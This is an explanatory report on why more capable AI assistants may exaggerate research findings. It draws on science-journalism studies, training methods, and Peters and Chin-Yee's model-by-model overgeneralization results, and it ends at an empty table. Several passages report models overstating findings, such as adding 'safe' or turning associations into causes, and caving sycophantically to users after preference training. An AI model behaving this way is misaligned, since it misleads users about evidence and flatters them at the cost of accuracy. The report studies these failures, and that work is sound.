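# Why more capable AI assistants might exaggerate research findings more: what studies of science journalism suggest

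## How research findings reach the public and how AI assistants are trained

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude can write, answer questions and summarize documents. It is built on a large language model, which is a statistical model of text. Scientists, students and reporters increasingly use assistants to learn what a study found. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) found in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* that several newer assistants exaggerated findings more than older ones did. This is surprising because newer models do better on most tests of ability.

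People exaggerated research long before AI assistants existed. Researchers who study press releases and health news have measured how often a retelling makes a stronger or broader claim than the original paper, and they have tested some of the reasons this happens. Those reasons may also apply to assistants, because developers train them on human writing and then adjust them toward the answers people like.

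### An invented coffee study

In a hypothetical study, researchers recruit 2,000 healthy adults in their fifties. Half drink at least three cups of coffee a day and half drink none. Ten years later, 100 of the 1,000 coffee drinkers (10%) have a certain liver disease, compared with 200 of the 1,000 who drink none (20%).

This is an observational study, which means the researchers record what people already do and what happens to them, without assigning them to groups. Such a study can show that coffee drinking and the disease are associated, but it cannot by itself show that one causes the other. Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, explain why with the example of wine. If wine drinkers have more of some disease, the wine may raise the risk, the disease may lead people to drink more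 wine, or some other factor may go along with both. Likewise, coffee may protect the liver, people whose livers are already failing may lose their taste for coffee, or coffee drinkers may drink less alcohol. Researchers call a third factor such as alcohol a confounder, and they can adjust their figures only for the confounders they measured.

A randomized trial avoids this problem. Researchers would randomly choose who drinks coffee, and with enough people the two groups would be much alike in alcohol use, income, early illness and everything else, measured or not. A difference in disease too large to attribute to chance would then suggest that coffee was the cause. But few people will change their coffee habits for ten years at a researcher's request, so researchers often have to rely on observation for questions like this. Reporters tend to miss the difference between the two kinds of study,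 and the physician Ben Goldacre (2014), in *Preventing bad reporting on health research*, says the media commonly present correlations as causes.

### Odds ratios

The coffee researchers would probably report their result as an odds ratio. The odds of an event are the number of people who had it divided by the number who did not. The odds are 100 divided by 900, or 0.11, for the coffee drinkers and 200 divided by 800, or 0.25, for the others. The odds ratio is the first figure divided by the second, or 0.44.

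The ratio of the two percentages is simpler. Dividing 10% by 20% gives 0.5, so coffee drinkers were half as likely to get the disease. Someone who mistakes the odds ratio for this ratio will think they were 56% less likely to get it. Researchers use odds ratios anyway, partly because they are produced by logistic regression, a standard way to adjust a yes-or-no outcome for confounders.

How far the two measures differ depends on how common the outcome is. In each row below, coffee drinkers are half as likely to fall ill:

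| Coffee drinkers who fall ill | Others who fall ill | Ratio of percentages | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 0.5 | 0.49 |
| 10% | 20% | 0.5 | 0.44 |
| 40% | 80% | 0.5 | 0.17 |

An odds ratio is close to the ratio of two percentages when an outcome is rare, but exaggeration is common enough that the two can differ widely. Sumner and colleagues found overstated causal claims in 81% of news stories when the press release had overstated the cause, and in 18% when it had not. The first percentage is 4.5 times the second, but the odds ratio is about 20. Peters and Chin-Yee report an odds ratio of 4.85 between summaries by language models and summaries by human experts, which their abstract describes as "nearly five times more likely". That description is correct for the odds, but not for the percentages. If 30% of the human summaries had contained a broad generalization, an odds ratio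 of 4.85 would mean that about 68% of the models' summaries did, a little over twice the human percentage.

### From the paper to the reader

The researchers write the paper for other specialists, starting with the journal's reviewers. Their careers depend on publishing, and notable results are easier to publish, but reviewers can insist on careful wording. So the paper might read, "High coffee intake was associated with lower odds of liver disease (odds ratio 0.44)." Near the end, the researchers discuss alcohol and acknowledge that all the participants lived in one city. Sumner and colleagues assume that in most papers, the pressure to publish already leads researchers to make the strongest claim their data can justify, which would leave little room for anyone later in the process to strengthen it.

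The same authors write the abstract, a single paragraph that readers use to decide whether to go on, and many read no further. Because space is short, the authors keep "Coffee drinking was associated with a lower risk of liver disease," which is still true, but leave out the details about alcohol and the city.

A university press officer then usually drafts a press release with the scientists, who approve it before it goes out. The release is written for journalists, and both the press officer and the university, which competes with others for attention, measure its success by the coverage it gets. It might open with "Coffee may protect the liver, study suggests," which is now a causal claim, though a cautious one.

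A reporter turns the release into a news story for the public. Reporters need readers, and Sumner and colleagues describe journalists who must produce more copy in fewer hours and who now rely on press releases as their main link to universities. Much of the exaggeration in the news is therefore already in the release. Our reporter adds to it by writing "Three coffees a day halve your risk of liver disease." This drops the word "may" and applies a result about 2,000 people in one city to every reader.

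Then somebody asks an AI assistant whether coffee is good for the liver. The assistant writes an answer for that one person, which may draw on its training and on the paper, the abstract, the press release or the news story, depending on what the user pasted in or a web search found. It might answer, "Coffee lowers the risk of liver disease, so three cups a day is a good choice," which adds advice that the researchers never gave.

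An assistant can also overstate a finding when it is summarizing the researchers' own words. In an example from Peters and Chin-Yee, researchers wrote in their abstract that caffeinated coffee "did not result in significantly more" early heartbeats of a certain kind than avoiding caffeine. In ChatGPT's summary, coffee "does not significantly increase" them. This small change turns a past result in one group of people into a general claim about coffee.

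Press officers are rewarded with coverage and reporters with readers. For part of an AI model's training, the reward is a literal score. Software scores the model's answers and adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

### How developers train an assistant

Training starts with pretraining, in which a model reads a huge amount of text and learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word. The result is a base model. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book on the later stages of training, explains that a base model continues a user's text instead of answering it. If asked to summarize a study, it might write a second request instead of a summary.

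OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text, from sources including the web archive Common Crawl, research repositories and general-interest sites. The Allen Institute for AI has published its training data in full. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, including a large collection of academic PDFs. Text gathered on this scale almost certainly includes press releases and health news as well as papers, so a model that learns to predict how people write about research could also learn to overstate it as they do. Peters and Chin-Yee raise this possibility. It does not explain why newer models would exaggerate more, unless the mix of text has changed. The share of text written by other models may have changed. OpenAI used GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 to write some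 of the training data for GPT-6 Astra, so the newer model could have learned habits from the older ones.

When a model writes, it gives every possible next token a probability. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks a token other than the most likely one. This almost never happens at 0 and happens more often as the temperature rises. Peters and Chin-Yee could set the temperature for some of the models they tested, but for the newer Claude Fable 5 on Amazon's cloud service, the temperature can only be 1.0 or left unset, according to AWS's *Claude Fable 5* page.

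The next stage is instruction tuning, also known as supervised fine-tuning. Developers show the model requests paired with good answers and train it to imitate the answers. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng et al., 2026) describes a complete training recipe from Amazon that uses about nine million such examples from 17 public datasets. Several of those datasets contain answers written by other models. If the sample summaries of research leave out caveats, the model will learn to leave them out too, and nothing at this stage corrects this because the training treats the sample answers as correct.

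*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes the standard version of preference training. The model writes several answers to the same request, and people rank them or choose the better of two. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices by giving each answer a score. In the usual formula, if answer A scores *a* and answer B scores *b*, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 1/(1 + e^(*b* − *a*)), so an answer that scores one point higher has a predicted 73% chance of being preferred. Finally, the developers train the assistant to write answers that score well, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the model they started with. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, explains a common shortcut called direct preference optimization, which trains the assistant on the preferred and rejected answers without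 a reward model. The leading companies still rely on human choices. In its 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5, Anthropic lists "preference selection" among the jobs it gives to crowd workers.

This training could teach an assistant to exaggerate. Suppose raters see two summaries of the coffee study, one that includes the note about alcohol and one that says coffee protects the liver. Few of them will have read the paper. If they choose the second summary even slightly more often, the reward model will learn to score that kind of answer higher, and the assistant will learn to write it. Peters and Chin-Yee suspect that raters may favor answers that sound confident and apply widely.

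There is some evidence that reward models penalize caution. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five of them on questions of fact, reasoning and arithmetic, adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the start of some answers. When both answers were wrong, all five models tended to score the plain one above the hedged one. When the correct answer was hedged, their accuracy in identifying it fell by 22.6% on average. These were short answers to questions with a known solution, and the hedge expressed the speaker's own doubt. In a summary of research, "may" usually expresses the scientists' doubt. A reward model could treat the two differently, but I would not count on it because the wording is so similar.

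Two other experiments compared models before and after the later stages of training. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested five pairs of models, each a base model and its finished version, on 22,267 factual questions. Wrong answers that a model assigned a probability of at least 95% were 10 to 35 times as common in the finished versions as in the base models. This measures the model's internal certainty, and an answer with a high probability can still be worded cautiously.

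Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, studied a different bad habit, measuring how often Olmo 3 dropped a correct answer when the user objected. The rate was 12% after instruction tuning and rose to 32% after preference training. Hardly any of the training examples involved a user correcting a fact, and none of those showed the model giving up a correct answer. The habit seems to have come mainly from about half of the training data, in which a large model wrote every preferred answer and a much smaller model, far less prone to the habit, wrote every rejected one. When the researchers trained on that half alone, the rate was 35%. When they swapped the labels so that the smaller model's answers were preferred, it fell to 0.6%. So preference training can pass on a habit that doesn't appear in the training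 examples, and it can also remove one. In Tülu 3, another open set of models, the same stage slightly lowered the rate.

The last kind of training is reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. The model attempts a math problem or writes a piece of code, a program checks the result, and the model gets credit if it is right. Much of the recent gain in reasoning comes from this stage. Exaggeration seems less likely to start here, since a wrong answer gets no credit however confident it sounds. But no simple program can check whether a summary is faithful to a paper. A program can check that the summary stays under 100 words, but that check gives the model no credit for including caveats, which take up some of those words.

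Training on checkable tasks doesn't necessarily undo the effects of earlier stages either. Olmo 3 caved in to users about as often after this training as before it. Amazon's recipe reverses the order, with checkable tasks early and preference training last, so the final stage teaches the model to give answers that a judge prefers. Chang and colleagues put preference training last because its reward is the easiest for a model to game, and they wanted to keep the model's exposure to it short.

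## What counts as exaggerating a finding

Researchers have developed several ways to identify and count exaggerations, and the same summary can count as exaggerated under one but not another. Most compare the source text, meaning the paper or abstract, with a press release, news story or AI summary that reports on it. An exaggeration is a claim in the report that is stronger, broader or more directive than the one in the source text.

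### Faithfulness and truth

A report is faithful if it agrees with its source text, whether or not the source text is right. Suppose the coffee researchers had forgotten about alcohol and written "Coffee protects the liver" in their abstract. An assistant that repeated the sentence would be faithful but would still mislead the user. An unfaithful report can also be true. For example, an assistant might summarize one trial of a statin, a type of cholesterol-lowering drug, by writing that statins prevent heart attacks. One trial of one drug cannot show that, but many other trials support it.

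Most researchers in this area measure faithfulness. Wright (2022) explains why in *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language*. Automated fact checking usually sorts claims into those the evidence supports and those it refutes, which misses the subtle changes common in science journalism. Wright proposes finding two texts that discuss the same result and measuring how their information differs. This is also easier than checking whether the result is true. A careful reader can compare two sentences about coffee and the liver without the specialist knowledge and many papers needed to decide whether coffee protects the liver.

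The drawback is that the result depends on the source text. Sumner and colleagues use the paper as their baseline without assuming that it is true. They point out that many papers already contain exaggeration, so their figures are probably too low. Peters and Chin-Yee also did not check whether the conclusions in their source texts were warranted.

The abstracts that summaries are judged against can also change over time. *SciZoom* (2026), a study of machine-learning papers, compares abstracts from before and after language models came into wide use. Hedges, which are words such as "may" or "suggests" that make a claim less certain, fell from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words, while the frequency of assertive words such as "prove" and "outperform" barely changed. If abstracts in other fields change in the same way, summaries without hedges will count as faithful more often, even though the research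 is no more certain than it was.

### Advice, causes and animals

Sumner and colleagues looked for three types of exaggeration. For each type, they assigned a level to the paper, the press release and the news story, and counted an exaggeration when the release or story had a higher level than the paper.

Their first type is advice, which has four levels:

- no advice
- implicit advice, such as a remark that exercising with a friend helps children keep fit
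- explicit advice to someone other than the reader, such as a recommendation that hospitals adopt a screening test
- explicit advice to the reader or the general public, such as "children who are thirsty should be encouraged to drink water"

They searched the whole text and recorded the most direct advice in it.

The second type is a causal claim based on correlational data. The researchers used a seven-point scale for this type. Their examples concern wine and cancer, and the table below applies the scale to the coffee study.

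| Level | Type of statement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No statement | (The text does not mention a relationship) |
| 2 | Explicitly no relation | Coffee is not associated with liver disease |
| 3 | Correlational | Coffee is associated with less liver disease |
| 4 | Ambiguous | Coffee linked to lower risk of liver disease |
| 5 | Conditional causal | Coffee might lower the risk of liver disease |
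| 6 | Can cause | Coffee can lower the risk of liver disease |
| 7 | Unconditionally causal | Coffee lowers the risk of liver disease |

They applied this scale only to observational studies, and didn't compare two texts if either was at level 1. In press releases and news stories they coded the title and the first two sentences, because writers of both put the main claim first. In papers they coded the abstract and the discussion. When statements differed in strength, they used the stronger one, so a paper with "associated" in its abstract and "might lower" in its discussion would be at level 5. This rule favors reporters, who can repeat the strongest claim in either section without being counted as exaggerating.

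The third type is a claim about humans based on research on animals, cells or simulations. A statement can be explicitly non-human, implicitly human or explicitly human. For example, "a pregnant mother's stress" is implicitly human, since the mother could be a rat, but "a pregnant woman's stress" is explicitly human. These claims matter because, by an estimate Sumner and colleagues cite, less than 10% of non-human research ever leads to a treatment for people.

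Two coders separately coded about a quarter of the texts and agreed 91% of the time. Their kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect, was 0.88. So people can apply these rules consistently, but that doesn't show that the rules identify the right sentences.

In *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases*, Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2019) applied nearly the same rules to newer press releases and found problems with two of the three types. They describe a study that links chocolate to a lower risk of disease. Many press officers would add a warning not to eat too much. If the paper contained no such warning, the rules would count this sensible addition as exaggerated advice, just as they would count "eat more chocolate".

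The causal scale has finer steps than readers notice. Bratton and colleagues cite a 2017 experiment in which readers did not consistently distinguish "associated", "linked" and "might". When researchers reanalyzed the original data without counting moves among those three levels, the number of exaggerations fell, but the main results held. Two later studies used simpler scales. *Causal interpretation of correlational studies* (Buhse, Rahn and colleagues, 2018) used five categories for German medical news, and *Claims of causality in health news* (Adams, Challenger and colleagues, 2019) used two, "strongly causal" and "cautious".

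### Generics, tense and recommendations

Peters and Chin-Yee study overgeneralization, which exaggerates a finding's scope by presenting a result about the people in a study as a result about a whole category of people or things. They look for three signs of it in the sentences that report results.

The first sign is a generic, a statement about a category with no quantifier such as "many" or "75%". "Coffee protects the liver" is a generic. Generics don't specify how many members of the category they cover, so "children like sweets" could be about some, most or all children. The second sign is the present tense. "Coffee drinkers had less liver disease" is about the people in the study, while "coffee drinkers have less liver disease" extends the result to coffee drinkers now. The third is an action-guiding claim, or recommendation, such as "adults should drink coffee".

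A text with at least one of these signs has a "generalized" conclusion, and a text with none has a "restricted" one. Peters and Chin-Yee then count in two ways. A *specific* overgeneralization is a single case in which the source text is restricted and its summary is generalized. The *overall* figure compares totals:

overall overgeneralization = generalized summaries − generalized source texts

For example, 20 of the study's 100 medical abstracts had generalized conclusions. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet was simply asked to summarize them, 31 of its summaries had generalized conclusions, so the overall figure was the difference, 11. But 14 summaries generalized a conclusion that the abstract had not (specific overgeneralizations), while three dropped a generalization that the abstract had made. The overall figure can therefore hide some exaggeration, and it is negative if more summaries drop a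 generalization than add one.

Because this method only labels each text as generalized or not, it cannot detect when a summary broadens a source that is already generalized. Of the 200 abstracts in the study, 108 were already generalized. Only 20 of those came from medical journals, so the other 88 must have come from the 100 abstracts in general science journals. That left only 12 general science abstracts for which a summary could score worse than its source.

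Hedges make no difference to the score either. "Coffee may protect the liver" and "Coffee protects the liver" both count as generalized. Peters and Chin-Yee acknowledge that many of the claims they counted contained words like "may" and "suggests", but they included them because the scientists may have had good reason not to generalize at all, even cautiously.

Coders easily agree on these signs. When a third researcher who did not know where the texts came from recoded 100 of them, agreement (kappa) ranged from 0.79 to 0.95.

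### Shifts in certainty

Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, measure how confidently a text expresses its claim. They suppose that every text *x* has a level of expressed certainty *c*(*x*) between 0 and 1. The change when a model rewrites a text is

δ = *c*(output) − *c*(source)

If δ is zero, the rewrite is as certain as the source. A positive δ means the rewrite is more confident, which this report calls certainty inflation, and a negative δ means it is more cautious. Belem and colleagues report the share of rewrites that shift up, the share that shift down and the total of the two. If 40 of 100 rewrites shift up and 20 shift down, the total is 60% and upward shifts are twice as common.

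Nobody can observe *c*. Belem and colleagues tried existing programs that score one text at a time, but these could barely detect an increase. One gave 0.997 to a sentence in which findings "suggested" that the liver matters in a certain disease, and 0.999 to a version in which they "strongly support" the idea.

To estimate δ directly, GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, compares the two texts. It receives them as Text A and Text B, without being told which is the original, and chooses one of five answers from "Clearly A" to "Clearly B", with "No Clear Difference" in the middle. It then repeats the comparison with the order reversed. If the two answers favor the same text but differ in strength, the weaker one counts. If they favor different texts, the pair counts as a tie. The result is a whole number from −2 to 2.

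To check the model's judgments, they had 129 people compare a total of 240 pairs of texts in the same way. The people did not agree much with each other. Krippendorff's alpha, which like kappa is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement, was about 0.25. The model's answers correlated at 0.47 with the average human judgment, while a typical person's answers correlated at 0.34 with the average of everyone else's. So the model judges at least as well as one person picked at random, but that is a low standard when people disagree this much.

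An earlier test with a simpler version of the instructions gives a rough error rate. Belem and colleagues prepared pairs of sentences in which they had deliberately changed the certainty or left it alone. The model recognized 99 of 100 decreases and 91 of 100 increases. When the two sentences were meant to be equally certain, it rated only 62 of 100 pairs as ties, reported a shift in 13, and gave inconsistent answers for the other 25. A small share of the shifts in an experiment could therefore be noise.

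In *Understanding Fine-grained Distortions in Reports of Scientific Findings*, Wührl, Wright and colleagues (2024) also asked people to judge meaning, but they kept four questions separate: what causal relationship the text describes, how certain it is, how general it is and how sensational it is. People with degrees in relevant fields rated 800 pairs, each made up of a finding from a paper and a version of it from the news or Twitter. Agreement was again low, with an average kappa of 0.21 for causality and 0.20 for generality.

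These figures are far below those for the coders who looked for generics or matched sentences to a scale, partly because those coders had more training in the task. It is also easier to agree on whether a verb is in the present tense than on whether a claim sounds more general. Researchers who want reliable scores therefore tend to measure grammar, even though they care about meaning.

### Spin and missing caveats

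Spin is wording that makes results look more favorable than the data warrant. Suppose the coffee researchers had found no difference in liver disease overall but a small one among women, and had opened their abstract with the result for women. A reader would get the wrong impression even though every sentence in the abstract could be accurate.

Researchers detect spin by comparing a text with the data, so they can find it in the paper itself. Sumner and colleagues cite an earlier study of spin in reports of randomized trials, which covered 70 press releases and 41 news stories. It found only four cases where the news contained spin and the abstract did not. An assistant that faithfully summarizes an abstract with spin will repeat the spin, and its summary will count as accurate under any method that uses the abstract as the baseline.

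A caveat is an explicit statement of a study's limits. One example Sumner and colleagues give, from a story about sweetened drinks, is that the study "cannot say definitively that sugary drinks raise your blood pressure". They recorded caveats separately from the exaggeration score. A story that opens with "Coffee lowers the risk of liver disease" therefore counts as exaggerated even if it adds a caveat further down, while one that opens with "Coffee is associated with less liver disease" doesn't, even if it has no caveat.

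The other methods also fail to check whether a summary leaves out a study's limits. Peters and Chin-Yee code only the sentences that report results, and Belem and colleagues do most of their tests on single sentences. An assistant could copy the main sentence of an abstract word for word, omit all the limits, and get a perfect score from all of these methods.

### Hard cases

**"Was associated" becomes "is associated".** In one abstract from the study by Peters and Chin-Yee, weight-loss surgery "was associated with a significantly lower incidence" of some cancers among adults with obesity. In the summary by the AI model DeepSeek, the surgery "is associated" with it. Peters and Chin-Yee list this change of tense as an overgeneralization. The two sentences rank the same on the scale that Sumner and colleagues use, because both are correlational. Neither contains a hedge, so a judge of certainty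 would probably see no clear difference.

DeepSeek's change from past to present tense could count as exaggeration, since the past tense ties the result to one group of patients. But it is an exaggeration at most in form, because the summary still attributes the claim to the study, keeps the comparison with patients who had no surgery, and limits the claim to adults with obesity. It seems harsh to give it the same score as another example from the same list, in which ChatGPT's summary turns a healthy habit that "was associated" with a lower risk of diabetes into a choice that "significantly lowers" the risk. That summary changes the tense too, but it also turns an association into a cause, a jump from level 3 to level 7 on the causal scale.

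Suppose a paper reports that wine is associated with cancer, and a news story reports that wine might increase the risk. The story counts as exaggerated because its claim is two levels higher on the causal scale. But someone rating certainty could easily find the story more cautious than the paper, because "might" is a hedge.

Both scores are right, because the sentence expresses a causal claim with low certainty. Wührl and colleagues give the example of a paper that found a correlation between fathers' conversations about weight and unhealthy dieting among adolescents. A report on the paper included a warning that parents who talk to their kids about weight "could" cause eating disorders. The causal claim became stronger, the certainty fell, and the scope grew from fathers to all parents. The causal scale combines the first two changes in one ranking, so its result here is confusing. An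 assistant that habitually turned associations into "might" claims would score worse than its rivals on that scale and better on a measure of certainty.

Peters and Chin-Yee quote an abstract about the diabetes drug dulaglutide. It concludes that a weekly dose of 0.75 or 1.5 mg "was superior to placebo" in controlling blood sugar over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, some of whom were also taking metformin or insulin. The drug had no effect on their body mass index. Meta's LLaMA 3.3 70B summarized this as a claim that dulaglutide is "an effective and safe treatment option" for controlling blood sugar in young people with type 2 diabetes.

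Here is how the summary fares under each method. Some of the scores are judgment calls.

| What the method looks for | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| More direct advice | Possibly exaggerated | "Treatment option" could be implicit advice; the abstract's conclusion has none |
| A stronger causal claim | Not scored | The method covers observational studies, and this was a trial against a placebo |
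| Animal results applied to humans | Not scored | The patients were human |
| Generic, present tense or action-guiding claim | Exaggerated | The summary has the first two signs and arguably the third |
| Greater generality, judged by meaning | Exaggerated | The dose, the 26 weeks and the comparison with placebo are gone |
| Greater certainty (δ) | Probably no change | Both texts state flatly that the drug works |
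| Spin | Unknown | A scorer would need the trial's data |
| Missing caveat | Not exaggerated | The conclusion contains no explicit caveat to leave out |

The summary is arguably action-guiding because Peters and Chin-Yee put a very similar sentence in that category, in which a model calls an operation on leg veins "a safe and effective treatment option". The certainty score is a guess based on the instructions that Belem and colleagues give their judge. In one practice example from those instructions, one text calls a drug "a known effective treatment", the other reports that evidence "demonstrates the efficacy" of the drug, and the correct answer is "No Clear Difference".

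The word "safe" stands out most in the summary because the conclusion that Peters and Chin-Yee quote does not mention safety. None of the methods has a category for a new claim like this, so the word affects the score only by making the sentence sound more general or more like a recommendation. The methods also can't show whether the drug is safe for young people, which depends on the rest of the trial and on other research.

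### The dispute over grammatical markers

In *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, a blog post about Peters and Chin-Yee's work, Grawitch objects that they measure changes in wording, not whether anyone is misled. A summary can count as an overgeneralization even if it expresses what most readers would reasonably infer from the study. Grawitch also thinks abstracts are the wrong baseline, because scientists keep them brief and defensible and save broader interpretations for the discussion section. People expect a summary to include some of that interpretation, but Peters and Chin-Yee count it as an error. Grawitch argues that they have no principled way to separate a plausible inference from an unwarranted one.

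Peters and Chin-Yee concede that generalizations are often warranted and can make science easier to understand. But they argue that a user who asks only for a summary of a text should get the claims in that text. They also compared summaries of 100 full articles with the articles themselves, so the complaint about abstracts does not apply to all of their results.

In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) tested whether the markers matter to readers. They took 18 one-sentence conclusions from psychology and medicine and wrote each one as a generic, in the past tense, and with a hedge ("might" or "the study suggests"). The readers were 192 laypeople, who had at most an undergraduate degree, and 240 people with graduate or professional degrees, most of them in psychology or biomedicine. Each person saw all 18 conclusions, six in each form, and rated on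 five-point scales how widely the conclusion applied, how credible it was, and how likely they were to read more about it, share it or use it. The researchers also put the same questions to ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, 50 times each.

Across all the groups, generics seemed to apply more widely than past-tense claims, which were rated 0.36 points lower, and hedged claims, which were rated 0.30 points lower. This is evidence that these markers are not only a matter of style. But the broader wording did not consistently make claims more believable. Past-tense claims were rated 0.05 points more credible than generics, and hedged claims 0.14 points less credible.

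The groups differed in how they read the same generics:

| Group | How widely generics apply, compared with laypeople's ratings | Credibility of generics, compared with laypeople's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Psychologists | −0.32 | −0.22 |
| Biomedical researchers | −0.48 | −0.24 |
| ChatGPT-5 | +0.25 | +1.05 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +0.53 | +0.69 |

A scientist who writes "statins reduce cardiovascular events" may mean something narrower than the public understands. Other people with advanced degrees, such as engineers and humanities scholars, did not clearly differ from laypeople, so the narrower reading seems to come from knowing the field.

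The results for the past tense fit Peters and Chin-Yee's argument less well. When a generic changed to the past tense, psychologists lowered their ratings by 0.49 points more than laypeople did. If the published differences are weighted by group size, laypeople's own drop was only about a quarter of a point. The two AI models barely distinguished between the tenses. Peters and colleagues accept that writing in the past tense may not do much to stop the public from overgeneralizing. This supports Grawitch on cases like "was associated" and "is associated", where the tense is nearly all that changes.

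The researchers also asked which wording was best for reporting a hypothetical treatment that had worked in a study. Among the people who chose one, 64% preferred "this study suggests that XYZ is an effective treatment", 16% preferred the past tense, and 6% preferred the generic. ChatGPT-5 chose the generic 52% of the time, often on the grounds that it was confident and easy for non-experts to use. DeepSeek picked the generic only twice in 50 tries and never chose "might". Many people also disliked "might", and one complained that it "avoids stating anything at all". Others worried that the past tense, "was", could imply that the treatment had stopped working.

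This study only partly answers Grawitch. People saw single sentences without context, whereas a summary usually has several sentences. The researchers also could not tell whether people who rated a generic as broad had been misled into believing the finding applied widely or had just recognized that the sentence was sweeping.

Careful wording can mislead people too. Gershman and Ullman (2023), in *Causal implicatures from correlational statements*, found that people who read that one thing "is associated with an increased risk" of another tend to infer that the first causes the second. A missing hedge is also not always a fault. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) reports that hedges are nearly universal in most fields but less common in a mathematics journal and an electronics journal, possibly because a mathematical result can be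 certain. It therefore makes more sense to check whether a summary dropped a hedge from its source than to count its hedges.

Grawitch's objection weakens claims about how often a model misleads readers more than it weakens comparisons between models. If 40% of a model's summaries contain a generic or present-tense claim that was not in the source, that doesn't mean 40% of them would mislead a reader. But when two models summarize the same abstracts, their summaries are scored against the same strict baseline, so a large gap still means that one model stays closer to its sources. The gap could also mean that one model was trained to explain findings and the other to condense them, and a count of grammatical markers cannot distinguish between these explanations.

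## The 2025 study in which newer assistants overgeneralized more

Peters and Chin-Yee began their study in January 2024 with four widely used models: GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo from OpenAI, LLaMA 2 70B from Meta and Claude 2 from Anthropic. In March 2025 they tested six newer ones to see whether models were improving: ChatGPT-4o, ChatGPT-4.5, LLaMA 3.3 70B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the chatbot from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

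The models summarized 200 abstracts, half from four leading medical journals, such as *The Lancet*, and half from four journals that cover many sciences, such as *Nature*. To avoid picking convenient examples, the researchers took the 25 most recent research abstracts from each journal, working back from December 2023. They also used 100 full articles about clinical studies from the medical journals. The models wrote 4,900 summaries, 4,300 of abstracts and 600 of articles. None of the newer models summarized the general science abstracts, so most comparisons between older and newer models depend on the 100 medical abstracts.

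Two researchers then coded every text as "generalized" or "restricted", looking for generics, the present tense and recommendations. Peters and Chin-Yee had registered these rules in advance. A third researcher, who didn't know where the texts came from, recoded 100 of them, only about 2% of the total. Peters and Chin-Yee don't say whether the two main coders also lacked this information, so those coders may have known which model wrote which summary. This probably made little difference, because the third researcher agreed closely with them.

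### Results for each model

Across all ten models, the odds of a generalized conclusion were twice as high in the summaries as in the abstracts. Peters and Chin-Yee found a statistically significant increase for six of the models: GPT-4 Turbo, both LLaMA models, ChatGPT-4o, ChatGPT-4.5 and DeepSeek. The result for ChatGPT-4.5 is doubtful. Its p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if only chance were at work, was 0.047, and the researchers had set a stricter limit of 0.025 because they were running several analyses.

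The table gives the results for the 100 medical abstracts when the models were simply asked for a summary. Twenty of the abstracts had generalized conclusions, so the excess is the number of generalized summaries minus 20.

| Model | How the researchers used it | Generalized summaries (of 100) | Excess (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Developer access | 34 | 14 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Developer access | 50 | 30 |
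| ChatGPT-4o | Chat website | 65 | 45 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | Chat website | 41 | 21 |
| LLaMA 2 70B | Developer access | 51 | 31 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | Developer access | 89 | 69 |
| Claude 2 | Developer access | 19 | −1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Chat website | 31 | 11 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Chat website | 40 | 20 |
| DeepSeek | Chat website | 46 | 26 |

The LLaMA models give the clearest comparison because both have about 70 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and the researchers used both through developer access with the same prompt and temperature. The number of generalized summaries still rose from 51 to 89 with the newer model. Size can't explain the increase, so the cause must be something else Meta changed, such as the training data or the later stages of training.

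The table has only three other pairs of models from the same company that the researchers used in the same way. GPT-4 Turbo produced more generalized summaries than GPT-3.5, by 50 to 34. Claude 3.7 produced more than Claude 3.5, by 40 to 31, but a gap that small could easily be chance. ChatGPT-4.5 produced fewer than ChatGPT-4o, by 41 to 65. So the four fair comparisons show two clear increases, one clear decrease and one uncertain result.

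The remaining comparisons mix developer access with the chat websites. On a website, the company adds hidden instructions and sets the temperature, and either could change how a model writes. As a rough check, GPT-4 Turbo's summaries of the same 100 full articles can be compared across the two routes. It summarized them once through developer access and three times through the ChatGPT website, which ran on GPT-4 Turbo when the study began. Compared with the articles themselves, the odds ratio for a generalized conclusion was 2.8 through developer access and 4.8, 4.5 and 9.0 on the website. These estimates are imprecise, but part of the apparent rise from GPT-4 Turbo to ChatGPT-4o may come from the switch to the website.

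The switch from developer access to the website is unlikely to explain all of the increase in overgeneralization. On the same articles, ChatGPT-4o's odds ratio was 24, well above any of the three earlier results from the website. No similar comparison is available for Claude. Its excess overgeneralization rose from −1 to 11 to 20 across the three versions, but the first increase coincided with the switch to the website.

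### Broadening and narrowing

A model can also narrow a claim, for example by turning "is effective" into "was effective". Peters and Chin-Yee point out that this happened far less often than the reverse. With the simple prompt, LLaMA 3.3 broadened 71 restricted conclusions and narrowed two generalized ones.

Part of that imbalance comes from the choice of texts. Since 80 of the medical abstracts had restricted conclusions, a model had 80 opportunities to broaden a conclusion and only 20 to narrow one. A careless model that changed 15% of conclusions at random would broaden 12 and narrow three. Its excess would be 9 points, even though it had no preference for broad claims. It is therefore better to divide each count by the number of opportunities:

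| Model | Restricted conclusions it broadened | Generalized conclusions it narrowed |
|---|---|---|
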